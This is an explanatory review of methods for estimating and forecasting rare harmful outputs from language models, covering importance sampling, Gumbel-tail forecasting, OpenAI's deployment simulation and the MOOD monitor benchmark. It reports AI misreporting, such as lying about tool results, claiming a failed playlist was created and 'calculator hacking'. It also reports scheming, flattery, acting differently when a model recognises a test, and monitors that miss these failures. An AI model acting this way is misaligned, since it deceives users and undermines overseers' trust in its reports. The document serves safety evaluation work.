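The comparison with ordinary sampling is weakest for the rarest failures, which most need a special method. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear once on average in 10,000 ordinary samples, and may well not appear at all. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too low for ordinary sampling to check. An estimate that low could be correct, or the altered model could have missed the kinds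 of harmful answer that the original is most likely to give.

Rewording a request often changed its elicitation probability enormously. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers quickly. A precise estimate for one query therefore says little about the next user who asks the same thing in different words. (Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst case among queries they had not tested.)

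The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It also relies on a language model to judge which answers are harmful. All five models were small and answered single queries without reasoning first.

### Sampling only from the original model

To avoid the risks of sampling from an altered model, Liu and colleagues sample only from the original, using a weighted ensemble method adapted from physics simulations. The model writes many responses in parallel, and the method pauses at regular intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups that contain few of them and discards some responses from crowded groups. Each response carries a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same. For example, 1 response with a weight of 0.01 can become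 10 copies with weights of 0.001, each of which continues differently.

The resulting estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but grouping them well makes it more precise. A toxicity score isn't much use early in a response because nothing toxic has appeared yet, so the researchers first group responses by the model's internal activity and switch to the score later.

For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped responses by toxicity score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Even with the best version, single runs were unreliable because the standard deviation of their estimates was larger than the probability itself, although the average over 40 runs was close to the reference value.

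Liu and colleagues also retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples. For disinformation, where the reference rate was 2.6%, the retested method gave 1.8% and the weighted ensemble gave 2.2%. For illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, the two methods gave 0.57% and 0.31% respectively. The weighted ensemble was closer both times, but the test was not demanding. At a failure rate of 2.6%, ordinary sampling would find about 27 failures in 1,024 tries, with a typical error of 19%.

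In addition, the altered model in the disinformation test gave harmful answers only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original, even though it is meant to give them more often. Either the retest didn't set up the method well or the method doesn't work reliably on these prompts, and the published results don't show which.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine samples from a whole series of altered distributions, from slightly to strongly altered. Each has the form

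new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λ × score),

where different values of λ favor higher or lower scores. This is the same kind of formula as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty. The samples from neighboring distributions overlap, which makes it possible to join them into a single estimate that runs from typical responses to extremely rare ones.

They applied this to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and had it continue one fixed opening. The rare event was a story that is hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. For the same number of generated tokens, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Many of the hardest stories to read were just a syllable repeated over and over.

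Dorman and colleagues also tested how reliable these estimates are by calculating confidence intervals from repeated runs and checking how much the estimates changed when the runs were twice as long. In the extreme tails, some changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

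The methods so far try to sample the rare event itself. Pernice and Aranguri measure how common it is in related models and extrapolate. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a variant of it with weaker safety behavior, which often complies with harmful requests. They then blend the two models' logits at every token:

blended logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (variant logits).

This is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. Goodfire's model diff amplification uses a similar formula to exaggerate the difference between two models, while this method interpolates between them.

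Pernice and Aranguri found that as α rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line once the rate is below 50%. Suppose a blend complies with a request 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for each increase of 0.2, so extending the line to the original model, at α = 1, gives 0.01%. A tester can measure the first two rates with a few hundred samples each, but measuring 0.01% directly would take tens of thousands.

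They tested the method on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The model answered some of these requests at least once in 100,000 attempts and never answered the others. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did, measured by AUC, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

That result is useful for deciding which requests to investigate, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, because a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would separate the groups just as well. The method also did better than importance sampling, but the version tested drew its samples directly from the variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to make the weights more stable.

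The evidence comes from a single small model. The straight line is an observed pattern with no theory behind it, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings. Errors also grow as the line is extended further beyond the data. In the example above, a 10% error in the slope would change the final estimate by a factor of about 1.6, and a curve in place of a line could change it much more. The method also needs a second model in which the failure is common. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models with less safety training, but outsiders often don't.

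### Which methods measure inputs and which measure outputs

If *c* is a query, a model's overall failure rate is

Σ P(*c*) × (elicitation probability of *c*),

added up over all the queries that users might send. Methods for rare outputs estimate the elicitation probability of one query at a time. Methods for rare inputs estimate how much of the total probability belongs to queries that cause a failure, usually for a model that always gives the same response to the same query.

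| Method | What it measures | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Rare inputs | One to four layers |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) and the staged version (Parulekar and Liu) | Rare inputs | One to four layers |
| Staged search over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Rare inputs, mixed with rare outputs for commercial models | Ten open models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
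| Importance sampling over responses (Angell and colleagues) | Rare outputs | Five small open models |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Rare outputs | A story-writing model and two small chat models |
| Combined altered distributions (Dorman and colleagues) | Rare outputs | A story-writing model |
| Extrapolation from a variant (Pernice and Aranguri) | Rare outputs | Qwen 3 4B |

Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to an entire test, including the step that selects the queries. The method would then cover rare inputs as well as rare outputs, but only inputs that this step could select.

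## Can small tests forecast failures at deployment scale?

Even if a model refuses all 1,000 queries in a test, the test can still help forecast its behavior on the next 100,000. One query might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and another of 1 in a trillion. The model will almost certainly refuse both on a single try, but the first is far more likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues use these differences in probability to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

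### Fitting a line to the ten worst queries

Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22 and one half scores 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest is a score that about 1/*m* of queries reach, the second highest one that 2/*m* reach, and so on. Fit a straight line, log(share of queries reaching ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
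4. Extend the line to the score that only 1 in *n* queries reaches, which serves as the forecast for the worst of *n* queries:

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−ψ(*n*))).

Under the formula, −log *p*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the top query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. Then −log *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

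| Number of queries | −log *p* for the worst query | *p* for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 (forecast) | 0.8 | 45% |

Taking the logarithm twice keeps every forecast below 100%. A simpler rule would multiply *p* by 100 at each step, since it has already risen a hundredfold, but that would give 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

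The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the top query in 1,000 had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%.

### Why extreme value theory suggests a straight line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve, and a similar theorem covers maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many draws tends towards one of three distributions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is

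1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(*x* − μ)/β) when *x* is large,

where μ and β set its position and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line in *x*. If the largest scores behave like a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores should be roughly straight too.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and picking the worst of *n* queries is a kind of optimization, so −log *p* might shrink in the same way as *n* grows. This analogy is a reason to try the formula, but it doesn't prove that the formula holds.

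Even a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line at the scale of a real test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the maximum of many draws from a bell curve also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, although the logarithm of the bell curve's tail keeps bending downwards. A line fitted to ten points on that logarithmic plot and extended far beyond them will overestimate the worst case.

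### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a key fact about making or handling it. The researchers then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to reply with a specific sentence revealing that fact. They made forecasts from small random subsets of the queries and compared the forecasts with results from larger subsets.

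The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of one order of magnitude means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Gumbel-tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, tests of 100 | 2.0 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error for the worst query, tests of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
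| Average error for behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for aggregate risk, tests of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average errors look worse because the misses were large. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The baseline's frequent underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would falsely reassure a developer.

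Using one fixed sentence meant the measurements took little compute, because a single pass through a model gives its probability of writing that sentence. But a chatbot can reveal the same fact in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Their predictions of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

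Another experiment involved no attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions from imaginary developers. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when none of the tested instructions have made the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

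Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which count any harmful answer. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, using 30% as a test to predict the rest. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

The predictions matched the remaining requests well, but this was an easy test. There were only a little more than twice as many remaining requests as requests in the test set, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

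### The test has to resemble real use

These forecasts all assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of queries grows. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release. They also warn that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new applications for it, changes that a forecast from last month's queries would not cover.

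The method is also untested at the scale it is meant for. The experiments forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the number of queries in the test. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000, and the errors may grow with the added distance.

A shared distribution isn't enough either, because a small test can miss a rare kind of query altogether. Schwarzer and Niekum work out when this happens. If a kind of query has frequency ε, the chance that it is absent from *m* test queries but present among *N* later ones is approximately

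e^(−*m*ε) × (1 − e^(−*N*ε)).

If a region receives 1 in 10,000 queries, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test queries will miss it and 100,000 later ones will include it. The ten highest test scores then all come from other kinds of query. If the missing kind is much more dangerous, the forecast will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the test.

When no such region exists, the method tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random scatter in the ten highest scores raises forecasts on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, their figures imply that the average forecast score for 100,000 queries would correspond to a probability of about 6%, and the average score of the actual worst query to about 2.5%. This may partly explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

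Schwarzer and Niekum also examined tails in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using a small Qwen model for some of the measurements. Three of the four main measures, including toxicity and the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, flattened out towards an upper limit, which makes forecasts too high. The shapes of the tails varied a lot, so no single correction would have fixed all the measures.

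### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Developers could also train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum split a set of queries into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group, and use the squared error of the forecast as a training loss. They reshuffle the groups at every step because, with fixed groups, the model memorized which group each query was in.

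Without a constraint, training often made the model predictable by making it worse, since a model that fails everywhere is easy to forecast. The researchers therefore blocked any part of the update that would raise a query's risk. Training could then correct a forecast that was too low only by making the dangerous queries safer.

They tested this on a game in which a model has to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were algorithm-optimized attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the larger group of 891 contained about three. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, their training cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold. Training the model directly not to leak the password made it just as safe as their training did, but improved the forecast less than 20-fold and changed the model's behavior in ordinary conversations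 over 100 times as much.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the improvement was only 1.4-fold over three runs, mainly because the original forecasts were already better. In a second experiment, where a small program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the new training reduced the squared error about 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training did.

The final test used new passwords but types of attack the model had already seen. Training could correct for the rare attacks only because the researchers had put some in the training data. A developer who doesn't know about a rare kind of failure can't deliberately add examples of it. Schwarzer and Niekum leave naturally occurring rare failures to future work.

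### Replaying past conversations

A more direct way to make a test resemble real use is to take it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation:

1. Pick recent user messages at random from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
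2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model count how often each listed kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on the new model's actual conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out business customers, the programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished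 a task.

One comparison tested Deployment Simulation against Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. It covered nine categories of forbidden content across three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the actual rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap was narrower across all 27 cases, with Deployment Simulation correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

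Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremist content. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the test showed no change, while the real failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. A large sample of ordinary conversations did pick up these changes.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality. The table gives some of them as rates per 100,000 responses.

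| | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

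Deployment Simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Singling out the categories that changed most favors the simulation, though, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on them. A developer also can't know in advance which categories those will be.

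Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, over 60 pairs from three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation provides the forecast and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates do. The simulation's predictions of whether rates would rise or fall are better evidence that the method detects changes.

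Williams and colleagues filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before the release, in March 2026. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. They later corrected two errors that had both favored their method. The corrected simulation still estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

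### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can go wrong because the new model's users send different messages or because the simulation doesn't work like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release, when they had GPT-5.4's own conversations:

- To measure the error from the simulated environment, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself and compared the result with its actual rates. The model and the messages are the same, so any difference has to come from the simulation or from chance.
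- To measure the error from changed inputs, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses to GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated responses to its own. Here only the messages differ.

The largest errors came mostly from imperfect simulation of the environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with a different version of the software than ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since fixed. Rates also varied considerably from week to week under the same model, so using only the most recent conversations might reduce errors caused by changes in inputs.

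Tools make the environment harder to simulate. An agent may search the web, edit files or run programs, and an unreleased model could do real damage by doing so on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, another language model simulated the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

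GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each conventional test. Recognizing a test is one reason a model might behave differently before release, and using replayed conversations largely removes it.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehavior

Counting works only for failures that somebody has already listed, so the method also includes an audit to find new ones. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT over this period, so the evidence for the audit is one retrospective success on a fairly common behavior.

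The study audited about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release and found no new behaviors. It then calculated how rare a new behavior would have to be to escape notice, assuming that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new behaviors to find. To limit the total chance of a miss to 5%, each behavior can have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. This requires about 20 expected occurrences, or a rate of 0.00286%, roughly 1 in 35,000. With 200,000 conversations, about as many as the study used from each of the earlier models, the same rule gives 1 in 10,000. If the audit overlooks some behaviors that occur ten times, behaviors more common than these rates could also escape notice.

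The lowest measurable rate is lower for a known behavior, because the grader can check for it specifically. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts this limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, a failure at that rate would occur about 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the rarest risks.

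### The same test with public conversations

Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, but not ChatGPT's private conversations. Researchers collected WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

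The forecasts were cruder but still informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, and the correlation was 0.65. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared with WildChat at a rate similar to the actual one, although those conversations were with models that had never shown the behavior.

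The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little of the work people now give to agents, so adding more conversations from it would not fix these errors.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their responses to be misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated auditor that invents high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical. One explanation is that a model's behavior in ordinary conversations is some guide to its behavior when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging explanation, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals,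 instead of the rare failures it was designed to find.

### Failures rarer than any in the data

Replaying conversations can't measure the rate of a failure that never occurs in the replay. If 200,000 responses contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 failures per 100,000. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count so that they can calculate ratios. This turns a count of zero into a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, which depends only on the sample size.

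When the failure is a rare output, the Gumbel-tail method can forecast failures too rare to show up in a replay of conversations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a common request once in ten million tries. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss it, but a tester who can compute or estimate such small elicitation probabilities could measure them on a few hundred queries and forecast how often the answer will occur among billions of queries.

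If a failure comes from a rare input, such as a harmful request in a little-used language, a small test will probably contain no such request. The scores of the other messages may show no sign of the problem either, in which case the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

Larger samples of real conversations include more of these rare inputs, and measuring elicitation probabilities would provide more information from each input. Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past usage, and Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Neither team has tried combining replayed conversations with a Gumbel-tail forecast. This combination would still miss failures that depend on new product features, such as a tool that wasn't available in past conversations.

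## How do rare inputs compare with a real change of distribution?

Replaying old conversations gives a good forecast only while people keep sending similar messages. When the messages change, either a rare kind of input has become common or a new kind has appeared. Old data can help a great deal with inputs that have become more common, but much less with new ones.

### When a rare region becomes common

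Let *p*ᵣ be region *r*'s share of the old data, *d*ᵣ its share of the inputs that users send now, and *E*ᵣ the model's error rate inside it. The error rate in use is

deployment error = *d*₁*E*₁ + *d*₂*E*₂ + … + *d*ₖ*E*ₖ.

Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*ᵣ gives

deployment error = *p*₁ × (*d*₁/*p*₁) × *E*₁ + … + *p*ₖ × (*d*ₖ/*p*ₖ) × *E*ₖ.

The fraction *d*ᵣ/*p*ᵣ is called the density ratio, and it is the weight given to each old result. If it equals 1 everywhere, the formula gives the average error on the old data. Importance sampling uses the same algebra, but the tester chooses where to draw the inputs. Here the old data are already fixed, and the weights correct for a change the tester didn't choose.

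The region introduced at the start receives 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the model fails on half of them. If the error rate is 2% everywhere else, the region accounts for 0.005 percentage points of a total error rate of about 2.005%. If the region's share grows to 1 in 100, a density ratio of 100, while the model and its error rate on each kind of input stay the same, the region accounts for 0.5 points of a total of 2.48%. At a billion queries a day, failures in the region rise from 50,000 to 5 million.

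A rare region can become common in several ways:

- **Events in the world.** An outbreak could turn questions about hantavirus vaccines, which Claude Opus 4.7 blocked in May, into an everyday request.
- **New users.** A company that launches its chatbot in Ethiopia will receive far more Amharic than its old logs contain.
- **Attackers.** Ordinary users may reach a weak region once in a million queries, but an attacker who finds it can send nothing else, and can post the prompt for others to copy. The density ratio then tends to be highest exactly where the model is worst.
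- **Training that rewards it.** A policy's responses are a reward model's inputs, so when training made "Okay" a common opening, it also changed what the reward model had to score.

The formula also assumes that the error rate inside each region stays the same, which isn't guaranteed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so two people with identical inputs could have different chances of being employed. Reweighting the original data could not have supplied the missing information, but adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

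### What reweighting old data costs

Reweighting is attractive because it needs no new labels. A developer who already has graded results for each region only has to count how often each region comes up now. But a few old results may receive most of the weight.

Suppose the developer has a million old test results. About 100 come from the rare region, including about 50 failures. After the region grows to 1 in 100 inputs, each of those failures is counted 100 times, so the region's estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is 50 × 100/1,000,000, or 0.5%, which is the correct value. But the 50 failures could easily have been 43 or 57 by chance, so the estimate has a typical error of 14%. A million fresh results would include about 5,000 failures from the region, for a typical error of 1.4%.

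With only 10,000 old results, the method is unreliable. There is a 61% chance that they include no failures from the region, which would make the estimate of its contribution zero. If they include one, the estimate is 1%, twice the true figure.

Statisticians summarize this loss as an effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains as the number of ordinary samples that would do the same job. A standard approximation is

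effective sample size = *n* / (average squared density ratio over the old data).

The table applies this to a million old results from when the region received 1 in 10,000 inputs.

| Region's new share | Density ratio | Effective sample size overall | Fresh results that would include as many examples from the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 992,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 505,000 | 10,000 |
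| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |

The overall figure can be high even when there is very little evidence from the region. At 1 in 100, the old data are equivalent to half a million fresh results overall, but they contain only as many examples from the region as 10,000 fresh results would.

One compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power below 1. An exponent of 0.5, for example, turns a weight of 100 into 10. The results vary less, but the correction is incomplete. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best exponent depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the change is and how accurate the estimated ratios are.

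If the regions are already defined, a developer can estimate the ratio by counting the old and new inputs in each. Otherwise, the developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it learns from equal numbers of each and gives an input a 99% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 99/1. These estimates are least reliable where old inputs are scarce, which is where they matter most. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

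A less ambitious approach is to choose weights that make a few summary statistics match. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) does this for models that make predictions about places. For a chatbot, the statistics might be the shares of each language and topic. These weights should be more stable, but they won't account for any change that the statistics don't capture.

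### Inputs that the old data never contained

For a novel kind of input, *p*ᵣ is zero and the density ratio is undefined. Suppose 1 in 100 queries is now of a novel kind and the model fails on half of those. The true error rate is again 2.48%. Reweighted old data would give 1.98%, because it includes only the errors on the other 99% of queries. Even a billion more old results would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

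Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove this in general. If every kind of input in use also has some probability in training, the correctly weighted training loss equals the loss in use. If some kinds have none, the weighted loss is too low for every possible model, because the sum leaves out their terms. (The proof assumes a loss that is always above zero, as the usual training losses are.)

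They illustrate the problem with colored points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The 200 training points come only from the two squares on the left, red on top and blue below. In one version of the test, the squares on the right have the same pattern, and a model trained on reweighted data does very well. In the other version, the colors on the right are swapped, and the model gets half of all the points wrong, no better than guessing. The training data are identical in both versions, so the model could not have learned from them which version it would face.

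One method splits a small set of labeled new examples into those that resemble the training data and those that don't. The familiar examples help set the weights on the old data, and the unfamiliar ones are added directly to training. In one test, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Its main training set contained only the digits 0 to 3, and the small set contained two labeled examples of each digit from 0 to 9. The method generally did better than earlier reweighting methods on tests like this, but someone first had to collect and label examples of the novel digits.

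Cai and colleagues compared rare inputs with a real change of distribution on the same task. They trained one employment model on data that overrepresented people aged 25 or under, and it was 69% accurate on the general population. Reweighting the existing data raised this to 80%. They trained another model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate. Reweighting couldn't help here because the data included no one older, so they collected data on people of all ages, which raised accuracy to 73%. The 80% and 73% figures shouldn't be compared because they come from different training data, but they show why a developer would want to know which problem it has before paying for more data.

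Their method for diagnosing a drop in accuracy can't always distinguish rare inputs from novel ones. It divides the drop into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already familiar, a changed relation between inputs and correct answers, and poor results on inputs that were "infrequent or unseen" in training. The third part combines rare and novel inputs. This makes little difference for reweighting, since a developer with no examples from a region has nothing to reweight, whether the region is rare or novel. The distinction does matter for deciding what to do next, because more data from the old source would eventually include a rare region but not a novel one.

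### The MOOD benchmark

It is hard to test how a safety classifier handles novel failures, because companies train their classifiers on huge private datasets and outsiders can't know what is missing. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own classifiers. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a deliberately narrow training set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, plus about 534,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. It tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that the researchers kept out of the training data.

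In one example, an assistant tries to create a playlist called "Gym Beats", receives an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and the conversations containing them are labeled safe, so a classifier can easily learn that conversations with tool calls are safe.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers combined it with detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is:

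- **Perplexity** measures how surprising the average token is to a language model trained on the safe conversations.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range on safe conversations, taking into account how much that activity normally varies in each direction.

They added the unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score, giving it the largest weight that didn't make the monitor miss more harm of familiar kinds. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the share of failures caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

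| | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm in the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
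| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
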